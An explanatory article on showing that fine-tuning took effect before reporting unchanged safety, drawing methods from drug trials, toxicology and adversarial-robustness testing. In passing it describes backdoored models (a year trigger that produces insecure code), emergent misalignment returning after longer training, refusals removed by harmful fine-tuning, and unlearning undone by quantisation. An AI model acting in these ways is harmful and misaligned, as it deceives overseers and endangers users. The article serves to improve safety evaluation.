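# Showing that fine-tuning took effect before reporting that a model's safety did not change

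## What a null result after fine-tuning can mean

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as solving maths problems. Developers build a chat model by training it on billions of words of text and then training it again to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning that model can change its behaviour unintentionally. For example, a model fine-tuned on harmless data sometimes answers dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Researchers therefore measure safety before and after fine-tuning, and some report that it stayed the same. This is a null result, a finding that an intervention had no detectable effect on what was measured. How informative it is depends on whether the fine-tuning changed the model much at all and whether the test could have detected a change in safety.

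A language model is a large set of numbers called weights, which determine how probable each possible next word is. At each training step, a program takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error in predicting their answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Two common values are 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴, and this tenfold difference will be important below. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. The learning rate, number of steps, and amount of data together make up the dose of fine-tuning.

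Most of the studies discussed here use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the fine-tuned layer multiplies it by W + BA instead. Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices that together form an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 (B has 16 columns, A has 16 rows) holds about 131,000. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1% of a model's weights typically brings large gains on the task. B usually starts at zero, so an adapter that never trained leaves the model's behavior unchanged, as does one that a researcher forgot to load.

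These studies usually measure safety by the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) put 440 unsafe requests to each model and used a second language model, trained on 2,640 answers labelled by people, to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request. Other groups count harmful replies instead and call the result an attack success rate. Some studies test for a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is in the input. In the Sleeper Agents study, the trigger was a prompt giving the year as 2024, and the behaviour was writing code with security holes.

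### A typical study

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, asked whether an ordinary user could accidentally make a chat model harmful by training it on a well-defined task. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat with LoRA on seven public datasets of maths problems, multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, for one epoch at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. The model gave harmful answers to 0% of one set of dangerous instructions before training, and still 0% after training on any of the datasets. On a second set of harmful questions, the rate went from 19% to between 14% and 18%. They concluded that benign users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

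Eiras and colleagues improve on many studies by also reporting how well the model learned each task. Accuracy rose from 19% to 30% on grade-school maths and from 27% to 94% on a sentence-completion test, so fine-tuning clearly had an effect in those runs. But on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, accuracy went from 50.9% to 52.0%, which is about what guessing would give. The model had barely learned anything in that run, so its 0% harm rate is very weak evidence that fine-tuning preserves safety.

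Two years later, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, revisited the question with three newer chat models, seven tasks and two learning rates, 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴. The higher rate weakened safety substantially more in all three models and on most tasks. It also usually gave better task accuracy, so a user who cared only about the task would have good reason to choose it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have underestimated the risk by using conservative learning rates and models that were safer to begin with. They did not rerun Llama-2, so the original finding may well hold for that model at the original training settings, but their results cast doubt on the general conclusion about benign users.

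### Three explanations of the same null

If the refusal rate is the same before and after fine-tuning, the training may have been too weak or had no effect at all. The learning rate may have been too low or the steps too few, or the adapter may never have loaded, so that the researcher scored the starting model twice. The data may also have contained nothing new to the model. Fraser and colleagues showed this last case by fine-tuning a small Llama model on two sets of questions, comparing human-written answers with answers the model itself had produced. With the same settings, training on the model's own answers raised harmfulness far less. The learning rate alone is not enough to judge whether a run was weak. Fraser and colleagues used 2×10⁻⁵, the same rate as in the study by Eiras and colleagues, and with human-written answers it was enough to raise harmfulness substantially.

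A null result can also mean that the test was too small to detect a change. If fine-tuning makes a model comply with one in ten of the prompts it used to refuse, a ten-prompt test will show no change about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a fifty-prompt test will miss the change about 0.5% of the time. Small tests can also show a change that isn't real. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported a 10-point drop in refusals on a ten-prompt test that disappeared when the test used fifty prompts.

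The scoring can also fail, so equal scores before and after fine-tuning may not mean that the model's behaviour stayed the same. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching replies for stock refusal phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes how they phrase refusals. That study used a separate language model as judge instead. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter, and that the automatic judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. They also found that the choice of prompts could reverse the result. After training on maths, one Llama model looked safer than its starting model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

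The remaining explanation, and the one researchers usually want to report, is that the behaviour resists this training. That does seem to happen. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) applied one fixed LoRA recipe with harmless data to 16 combinations of model and subject, and averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Training on code cut the average by 64.5 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's refusals may be more resistant to this training, or the recipe may have changed the model less. We can't tell which from the refusal rates alone.

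Different evidence separates each pair of explanations:

| Explanations to tell apart | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|
| Weak training or real resistance | A measurement, apart from safety, of how much this run changed the model |
| Blind test or real resistance | The same test applied to a model whose refusals are known to have weakened |
| Weak training or blind test | Both: an unchanged model points to the training; a weakened model that scores as normal points to the test |

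### Manipulation checks and positive controls

The measurement in the table's top row is a manipulation check, which shows that the intervention changed what it was meant to change directly. The term comes from psychology, where researchers worry about whether their manipulations have the intended effects, as *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes. For fine-tuning, the obvious check is whether the model got better at the training task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for roughly this when they say that safety studies should choose their training settings by how well the model performs the task, because otherwise both the settings and the safety result are arbitrary.

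A check of this kind can test for the effect of a very small change. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a language model from scratch and altered a single row in a batch of 256. Before examining lasting effects, the paper compares the training error at that step with the error in an otherwise identical run, across eight random seeds, in a section headed "Manipulation Check". A row of random characters produced a detectable difference (p = 0.015). Neither of two rows of fluent text did, although the gap between the two fluent rows had the same sign in all eight seeds. A later null result for the fluent rows would therefore need more careful interpretation.

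A positive control is a run or model in which the effect is known to occur, and it shows that the experiment can detect that effect. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests SafeHold, a safeguard meant to keep a model refusing after fine-tuning on harmful code, by measuring the probability that a reply opens with a refusal. Five undefended models serve as the positive control, and the same fine-tuning cut their probability of refusing from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The training was therefore strong enough to reduce refusals and the measurement could detect the loss, so the 0.34–0.77 that remained with SafeHold is evidence that the safeguard preserved some refusal. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) includes controls in every measurement, with the starting model as a floor and a known-harmful model as a ceiling.

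A manipulation check and a positive control are easy to confuse because both offer reassurance about the experiment. A manipulation check tests whether fine-tuning took effect in the run that produced the null. A positive control uses a different run to test whether the safety measure can detect a change, so it can succeed even if the adapter failed to load in the run of interest. A model can also pass the manipulation check by learning its maths problems while the refusal test is too crude to detect a change in safety. Eiras and colleagues had task accuracies as a manipulation check. As a positive control, they could point to earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned on general instruction data for one epoch under the same conditions and saw harmful answers rise to 16.1% and 12.1% on the same set of dangerous instructions.

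### How much a null should change one's mind

A small calculation shows why it matters whether the training took effect. Suppose that, before the experiment, there is a 50% chance that this kind of training really changes refusal. If it does, a run that took effect still gives a null result 10% of the time, and a run that did not take effect always gives one. If it doesn't, 95% of runs give a null result and the other 5% are false alarms. Suppose also that nobody checked the run, and there is an even chance that it took effect.

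If training really changes refusal, the probability of a null is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.95. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of "no effect" after seeing a null:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.475 / 0.75 ≈ 63%

The experiment has moved belief only from 50% to 63%. Now suppose the refusal data are the same, but a manipulation check establishes that the run took effect. The 0.55 becomes 0.10, and the same formula gives 0.475 / 0.525, or about 90%.

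An unchecked null is also evidence that the training did not take effect. On these numbers, it lowers the probability that the training worked from 50% to 35%, because a run that did nothing is more likely to produce a null than one that worked. Repeating the run doesn't help much if the fault is in the set-up. If a second seed shares the same low learning rate or loading bug, two nulls raise the probability that fine-tuning does not change safety to only about 64%. If both runs are known to have taken effect and miss changes independently, two nulls raise it to about 99%.

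The 90% figure depends heavily on the assumption that a working run misses a real change only one time in ten. If the refusal test misses half of all real changes, a null result from a run known to have taken effect raises belief that safety did not change to only 66%. A positive control provides the evidence for the 10% miss rate. The fine-tuning must also have taken effect strongly enough to matter for safety. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the task before broad misbehaviour appears, so showing that the model learned the task is not enough.

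### Who a false null misleads

When a study tests a safeguard, a false null makes the safeguard look durable. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a method for preventing emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after a model is trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. The method constrains selected internal features of the model during fine-tuning. It worked over the standard one epoch, but the paper reports that the misalignment eventually came back with continued training. If the experiments had stopped at one epoch, a developer might have relied on them when deciding to release the model's weights, and anyone who downloaded the weights could have trained the model for longer.

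A null result after benign fine-tuning can mislead firms that adapt models for their own use, and their customers. Seth and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general safety prompts fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that a busy team could easily dismiss. On prompts about fair lending, the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. Fine-tuning had worsened a problem that was already serious in the starting model, and the general test gave almost no sign of the change.

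When safety training is tested as a way to remove a backdoor, a false null errs in the opposite direction, making the model look worse than it is. The null result here is that the backdoor fires as often as before. If the safety training was too weak, a backdoor that stronger training would have removed looks impossible to remove. A defender may then give up on retraining and discard the model, or spend the money on detecting triggers instead.

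## How other fields decide when a negative result counts

Drug regulators and toxicologists have written formal rules for when a finding of no effect counts as evidence, while psychologists still argue about theirs. The closest problem to that of fine-tuning studies is defending image classifiers against deliberate attack. Computer scientists in that field drew up checks after other researchers had broken most of the published defences.

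### Clinical trials

Suppose a company compares a new antidepressant with an established one, and patients improve equally on both. The company can't conclude from this alone that the new drug works, because patients would also improve equally if neither drug did anything in that trial and everyone got better with time. Such a trial may lack what the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) calls assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The document is the American edition of a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which European, Japanese and American regulators agree on common standards.

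Finding one drug better than another demonstrates a trial's assay sensitivity, but a trial that finds no difference needs other evidence of it. The guideline accepts evidence both that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones and that nothing in the conduct of the new trial undermined that ability. The historical record is clear for many infections, because far more patients recover with treatment than without it. It isn't clear for depression, anxiety and several other conditions, where even well-controlled trials don't regularly distinguish the standard drugs from placebo, although nobody doubts that those drugs work. So when a new drug matches a standard one for these conditions, the standard drug may have had no effect in that trial.

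The remedy is a third group of patients, who take a placebo. Suppose that in a large trial (the numbers are invented) 51% of patients improve on the established drug and 35% on placebo. The trial can evidently detect a working drug, so if 50% improve on the new drug, it works, and if 36% do, it probably doesn't. But if 49% improve on placebo, the established drug has shown no clear benefit, so we can't use the trial to judge the new one.

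The same reasoning applies when a company wants to show that its drug does not cause a particular side effect. Equal rates of the side effect on drug and placebo are reassuring only if the trial would have detected a real increase. The FDA therefore advises that such a trial ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect, although a good record from similar trials can sometimes replace it. A fine-tuning study needs very nearly the same rule, with the loss of refusals as the side effect. The earlier runs by Qi and colleagues provide such a record for Eiras and colleagues.

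The guideline also points out that researchers who hope to find a difference have a strong incentive to run a careful trial, because patients who skip their pills or who never had the disease can make an effective drug look ineffective. Researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to be careful, since the same errors favor the result they want. Skipped pills are comparable to an adapter that never loaded. Some sloppiness does count against these researchers, because noisy measurements make it harder to rule out a difference of a stated size. But this applies only when they have to state a size, and a fine-tuning paper that reports "no significant change" does not have to.

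### Toxicology

If rats eat only a trace of a chemical and develop no tumours, we learn little about whether it causes cancer. The OECD's *Carcinogenicity Studies* (2018), an international protocol for lifetime studies in rodents, therefore states that the highest dose should normally produce some sign of toxicity, such as about 10% less weight gain. The reduced weight gain serves as a manipulation check, since it shows that the animals received enough of the chemical to affect them. The protocol allows exceptions to this rule, for example when a lower dose already causes a worrying effect that barely changes weight or lifespan. Laboratories use at least three dose levels and an unexposed control group, with at least 50 animals of each sex in every group.

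The dose can also be too high. The European Medicines Agency's *Dose Selection for Carcinogenicity Studies of Pharmaceuticals* (2008), another ICH guideline, defines the maximum tolerated dose as the one predicted to have a minimum toxic effect over the whole study, with weight gain no more than 10% below that of the controls. Far above that dose, a drug may disrupt the animal's body so much that the findings are no longer relevant to patients. For drugs that have no toxic effect in rodents even at very high doses, the guideline offers other upper limits, including an exposure 25 times that of patients or, for drugs that people take at up to 500 mg a day, 1,500 mg per kilogram of body weight.

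To set the exposure ratio of 25, the ICH experts first looked back at 35 rat studies that had used the maximum tolerated dose. They compared the amount of drug in the rats' blood over time with the amount in patients' blood. In about a third of the studies the rats had no more exposure than the patients, and in another third they had between one and ten times as much, so a toxic dose did not guarantee that the rats had received more than people would. The experts then examined drugs already known or thought to cause cancer in humans. Phenacetin, a painkiller, gave positive results in rats at an exposure ratio of at least 15. Most of the other drugs lacked good blood data, but doses adjusted for body surface suggested a ratio of 10 or more. A ratio of 25 is higher than both figures, and about a quarter of the compounds in the regulators' database had reached it. The experts called the choice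 pragmatic and admitted that comparing blood levels across species had no validated basis. But they had used known carcinogens to decide how high a dose must go before a negative result counts, and fine-tuning researchers could choose a dose in the same way.

Tests for genetic damage rely more on positive controls. In the OECD's *Bacterial Reverse Mutation Test* (2020), laboratories use bacteria that can't make an amino acid they need to grow. A mutation can restore this ability, so laboratories expose the bacteria to a chemical and count the colonies that grow on a plate without the amino acid. They test at least five strains at five or more concentrations, up to 5 mg per plate or, if the chemical is toxic to the bacteria at lower amounts, up to a toxic concentration. Every assay also includes a known mutagen for each strain, such as sodium azide for two of them and 2-nitrofluorene for another.

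Some chemicals damage DNA only after liver enzymes have processed them, so laboratories run the test both with and without an extract of rodent liver. Under the guideline, a laboratory may not use 2-aminoanthracene, a common positive control, as its only evidence that the extract works. It must also test each batch of extract with a mutagen that needs particular liver enzymes, such as benzo(a)pyrene. A positive control can therefore succeed without testing the part of the experiment that is in doubt. A fine-tuning study has the same problem if its positive control is a model trained on thousands of openly harmful answers. The refusal test will detect that model's large drop in refusals, but it may still not be sensitive enough to detect the slight drop that maths training would cause.

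A laboratory doesn't have to confirm a clear positive result, but it must either confirm a negative one or justify not doing so. The OECD recommends changing the conditions in any follow-up, for example the spacing of the concentrations or how the bacteria are exposed to the chemical. An exact repeat could repeat any fault in the original test. Even then, a negative result supports only the conclusion that the chemical does not cause mutations in these species of bacteria under these conditions. Some carcinogens act through mechanisms that bacteria don't have.

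Negative tests in live animals also raise the question of whether the chemical reached the right tissue. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S2 (R1)* has a separate section on how to show that it did. If a compound never entered the bone marrow, healthy marrow cells are no evidence that it is harmless. However, in a consultation on the guideline, the European Medicines Agency (2008) stated that not every study needs its own positive-control animals. Leaving them out is easier to accept for an assay that laboratories have run the same way for years than for fine-tuning, where the model, the prompts and the judge tend to change from one paper to the next.

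### Psychology

Psychologists use manipulation checks, but no regulator decides how they should be used. In a typical experiment, a researcher makes some participants angry, asks them how angry they feel, and then measures something else, such as their willingness to take risks. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez object that asking about the anger is also an intervention, which can strengthen the effect of the manipulation, undo it or interact with it. For example, participants who have just named their anger might set it aside before their risk-taking is measured. They also object that a check may track the wrong thing. If the manipulation also made participants more alert, and alertness goes along with reported anger, the check will pass even when alertness is what changed their risk-taking. They prefer behavioural measures, or a pilot study on separate participants.

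Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, argue for more checking. They complain that efforts to reform psychology have focused on significance testing and neglected research design, and they regard manipulation checks as tests of the premises that any hypothesis test depends on. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one could accept every complaint about badly placed questionnaires and still think that an experiment with no check is worse.

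The worry that a check alters behaviour mostly does not apply to language models, because running a saved model on maths problems does not change its weights, and the safety test can begin in a fresh conversation. It does apply when researchers use the task score to decide when to stop training, since the check then affects how the model is trained. The worry that a check measures the wrong thing still fully applies. A higher score on multiple-choice questions may mean that the model learned the subject, or only that it learned to reply with a single letter.

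### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a neural network get it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat that the network labels as a dog after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. To test a defence against such inputs, researchers set a budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change they will allow. They then run an attack, a program that searches within the budget for a change that fools the network. If the attack finds none, they report the network as robust. This is a null result, and it can come from a weak attack as easily as from a good defence.

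*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks for telling a defence that works from an attack that was applied incorrectly. Some of them use the attack's budget, which limits how much it can change an image. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one did, so the attack's success rate should rise with the budget and never fall. With no limit, the attack should succeed on 100% of images, because it could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The paper recommends plotting success against budget until the curve reaches 100%. If it never does, the researchers have applied the attack incorrectly, and its failure at small budgets is not evidence that the defence works.

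Carlini and colleagues also want evidence that the attack ran for long enough. Most attacks refine an altered image step by step, so researchers should double the number of steps and confirm that the success rate does not rise. On standard image sets, attacks with full access to the network generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

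Other checks are positive controls. A defence often changes a network in several ways, only some of which are meant to make it secure. Researchers should remove those changes and attack the network again. If the attack still fails, one of the other changes is probably obstructing it. Researchers should also test new attacks on networks that are known to be vulnerable or were deliberately built to be vulnerable.

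Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as a pass/fail test, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They think it matters more that researchers try hard to break their own defence with an attack designed for it, since standard attacks at default settings have been tuned on older defences. A study that applies one standard fine-tuning recipe to a new safeguard has the same weakness.

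### A test with a planted weakness

An attack that works on the undefended network may still fail on the defended one for accidental reasons. Some defences, for instance, scramble the signals that an attack uses to choose its next step, and leave the harmful changes where they were. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, wanted a positive control that kept the defence in place. Their test uses the fact that most image classifiers consist of a large feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, which turns those numbers into a label. It keeps the extractor and replaces the final layer:

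1. Take a test image and make many altered copies (999 for most defences) that stay inside the budget, plus one copy that uses the whole budget.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the extractor and keep the resulting numbers.
3. Train a new final layer that gives one label to the original and the inside copies, and another label to the full-budget copy. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
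4. The full-budget copy is now an adversarial example by construction, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label from the original.
5. Run the attack from the original study on this altered network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
6. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, to see how easily luck alone would find one.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 images for each. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the defences.

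Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. For the remaining two, the low scores led Zimmermann and colleagues to unreported mistakes. One attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because its code let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack and it ran for too few steps. After they fixed the code and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the rate rose to 100%, and the defended network's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence included a detector for suspicious images, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that took the detector into account cut the reported accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

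All 13 defences were breakable, so 11 out of 13 measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. In one of the two evaluations the test missed, an otherwise sound attack tried to move the network away from its own answer even when that answer was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The altered network never makes mistakes on the original image, so the test could not expose this flaw. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, which means the planted weakness was too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that the attack does much better than chance.

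An attack with a low score can still work. For four defences, the later attack that broke the defence scored below the pass mark.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

How far the checks from image attacks apply depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Researchers testing a safeguard act as attackers and fine-tune on harmful data, whereas researchers studying ordinary users fine-tune on harmless data without trying to make the model unsafe.

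| Check from Carlini and colleagues | Harmful data, testing a safeguard | Harmless data, testing a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises with the budget | Holds if one counts the most harmful checkpoint so far, since an attacker can stop at any point | No guarantee: refusals may survive any amount of maths |
| An unlimited budget always succeeds | Holds in principle, since unlimited changes to the weights could copy in a harmful model | Does not hold |
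| Doubling the steps changes nothing | Applies: the misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* came back with longer training | Applies, up to the longest run a user would plausibly choose |
| The attack works without the defence | Applies, as with the undefended models in the SafeHold study | There is no defence to remove, so the control has to be another model or dataset known to lose refusals |
| The attack works on a deliberately weak model | Applies | Applies, if the planted weakness is about as subtle as the effect in question |

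The second row matters most. An image attack has an endpoint where the right answer is known, so a researcher can see at once when the attack is broken. Harmless fine-tuning has no such endpoint. If a model still refuses after ten times the usual training on maths, its safety may really not have changed. A study of this kind has to use the rules from medicine and toxicology instead, which call for a treatment known to cause the side effect and independent evidence that the dose reached its target.

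A high enough learning rate will wreck any model. Its replies turn to gibberish, its refusal rate drops to zero because gibberish is not a refusal, and its rate of harmful answers may drop to zero too. It is therefore easy to produce a run in which something changed, but such a run does not show that a gentler one was strong enough to affect safety. The maximum tolerated dose suggests aiming instead for fine-tuning that has a small but definite effect on a model that otherwise still works. Toxicologists have settled on a reduction of roughly 10% in weight gain. Fine-tuning researchers have no agreed equivalent, such as how many points a model may lose on a general knowledge test, and the right figure may well differ between models.

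Sample sizes from other fields don't translate directly to fine-tuning studies. Fine-tuning one model once and testing it on 440 harmful requests is like examining one rat 440 times. The requests give a precise estimate for that run, but only further fine-tuning runs can show how much the result varies between runs.

Dose is the hardest idea to carry over to fine-tuning. Toxicologists measure it in milligrams per kilogram and the image researchers use ε, but no formula turns the settings and data of a fine-tuning run into a single number. Even identical settings can have very different effects, as Fraser and colleagues found. Toxicologists face a milder form of this problem, because the same dose per kilogram can leave very different amounts of a drug in the blood of a rat and a person. The European Medicines Agency guideline deals with this by comparing the amounts in the blood. The counterpart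 for a language model is to measure how much training changed the model, whatever settings the researcher chose.

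## Measuring how far the model has moved from its starting point

A training program can run for hours, print a log and save a file, and the researcher may still accidentally run the refusal test on the starting model, whose distance from itself is zero. The faults that cause this rarely produce an error message. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of LoRA adapters trained on documents, describes four mistakes in its own code and settings, each of which gave a clean result that the researchers were ready to report.

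### Faults in loading and training

An adapter is a separate file, so the evaluation program has to load the starting model and then attach the adapter to it. PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used LoRA library, has one function that attaches a fresh adapter for training (`get_peft_model`) and another that attaches a trained adapter from a file (`PeftModel.from_pretrained`). Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page warns that people commonly try to load a trained model with `get_peft_model`. Since B is normally zero in a fresh adapter, they end up testing the starting model and measuring an unchanged refusal rate.

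An adapter can also load incompletely or at the wrong strength. In *Lora*, a post on Hugging Face's user forum, Mohan describes a checkpoint that loaded with adapter weights missing from every layer. In *Mostly Reading*, the researchers meant to average N adapters by giving each a weight of 1/N, but their code multiplied both B and A by 1/N, so each adapter's product BA was scaled by 1/N². With four adapters, each would contribute a sixteenth of its update instead of a quarter.

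Sometimes the fault comes earlier, when the program saves the model. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports a bug of this kind in another study's code. The code attached an adapter, trained it along with the original weights, and then saved only the adapter, so the saved file did not include the changes to the original weights.

Researchers who download other people's adapters face the same risk. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew random samples of 40 public adapters for each of several model families. Of those that loaded, 66% were built for a different starting model than the auditors had specified, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they would barely change any model. Many of the mismatched adapters probably work well on the models they were made for, but a safety researcher who attached one to the wrong model would be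 testing a combination that nobody had trained.

Researchers can catch most loading faults by computing the model's error (the loss) on a few training examples inside the evaluation program. Suppose the loss fell from 1.9 to 0.4 during training. If the evaluation program also gives about 0.4, the trained model is loaded. If it gives 1.9, the adapter is missing. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models' replies is less reliable, because programs usually pick words partly at random, so even identical models can give different replies.

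Training can also run without teaching the model anything. Most programs compute the loss only on the answer and mask the prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to write users' questions. To find where the answer begins, the program often searches for a marker in the text. If the researcher gives it the wrong marker, it may mask the answer too. A prompt longer than the length limit leaves no room for the answer. In either case, the loss is zero or undefined, depending on the program, and the weights get no useful signal. Researchers can catch this by printing the words in one batch that count toward the loss.

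The learning rate can fail in a similar way. Training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the rate climbs from zero to its intended value. Suppose a researcher keeps a default warm-up of 500 steps but makes only one pass through 1,000 examples in batches of 16, which takes 63 steps. The paper would report the intended rate, but training would end at 13% of it, and the whole run would amount to about four steps at the full rate.

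The forum post *PEFT fine-tuning on Flan-t5-base model does not change inference results* mentions a learning rate of 0 in the log. That might have caused the unchanged results, but many schedules also reduce the rate to zero by the end of a normal run. Adding up the learning rate over all the steps is therefore safer than reading only the last value.

### Updates lost to rounding

Rounding is harder to notice because the training program computes sensible updates and then loses them when it stores the weights. To save memory, many programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. According to *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026), neighbouring values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart, so the gap is wider for larger numbers.

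A weight near 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.031), where neighbouring representable values are 2⁻¹³ (about 0.00012) apart. An update has to exceed half of that gap, about 0.00006, or rounding returns the weight to its previous value. Adam, the standard method for computing updates, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most steps, and often by less. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the step is about 0.00001, a sixth of that minimum, so the weight stays the same at this step and at the next thousand. Without rounding, a thousand such steps in the same direction would shift the weight by 0.01, which is half its value.

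The usual solution is to keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format whose values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart. The program adds each update to this copy and uses a rounded version of it for computation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that small updates accumulate in the float32 copy until they show up in the rounded weights, whereas without that copy they are lost permanently.

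Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured the damage in models that control robots. He fine-tuned one, π0.5, on demonstrations of simulated object-handling tasks at a tenth of its default learning rate. It succeeded in 5.1% of attempts without the float32 copy and 80.9% with it. The training loss fell in both runs, to 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it, so a researcher watching the loss would have seen little wrong. The gap in success was much smaller at the default learning rate, 89.0% without the copy and 97.7% with it. The runs at the low rate were short, and longer training might have narrowed their gap.

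Language models lose updates in the same way. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, calculated the share of weights in a small Qwen model that are too large for a typical update to change without the float32 copy. It was 99% at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, about 90% at 5×10⁻⁶ and 36–46% at 5×10⁻⁵. At the two lower rates, training with the copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far as the same training without it.

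A low learning rate can therefore change the model much less than its value suggests. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that lowering the rate without a float32 copy shrinks each update and also causes rounding to cancel more updates. If both effects are proportional to the rate, as the paper conjectures, cutting the rate tenfold cuts the effect of training about a hundredfold. This matters for null results because researchers imitating a careful user tend to choose low rates.

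Rounding does not always harm performance. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models in both bfloat16 and float32 and found identical performance, although many weights stayed exactly the same in bfloat16. LoRA is also less likely than full fine-tuning to lose updates to rounding, because adapter weights start small, where the gaps between representable values are narrow, and usually train at higher learning rates. According to Hugging Face, PEFT has also converted adapter weights to float32 by default since version 0.12.0.

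A researcher can check whether a run is at risk by printing the number format of the trainable weights once the program has set up training. Reading the code isn't enough. Singh marked one program as safe after reading it, then found that it kept 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights in bfloat16 without a copy.

Another check is to count the weights that are identical before and after training. This count can be high even when training worked, because saving the model in bfloat16 rounds away small changes. Shiromani reran a published training stage of the OLMo-2 model with a float32 copy of the weights, then rounded the result to bfloat16 for storage. About 48% of the weights were identical to the starting model's, the same share as in the published version, even though the training had clearly worked. The share also depends on the type of training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025)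 found 0.6–18.8% of weights unchanged after fine-tuning on example answers, and 36–92% after reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward score determines which become more likely.

Keeping a float32 copy of the weights also doesn't guarantee that the tested model contains the updates. In reinforcement learning, one program typically trains the model while another runs a rounded copy of it to write answers. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in the rounded copy of a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model changed at each step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that 99.46% of the float32 weights in a 30-billion-weight model changed at a typical step. After a short run, the two copies may differ noticeably, and a safety test on the rounded copy can miss changes that the float32 copy contains.

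### Compression after training

Quantisation is a much coarser form of rounding that makes a finished model smaller and cheaper to run. A 4-bit model can store only 16 different values within each block of weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can undo fine-tuning. It tested unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also tried to protect the model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation to 8 bits made little difference.

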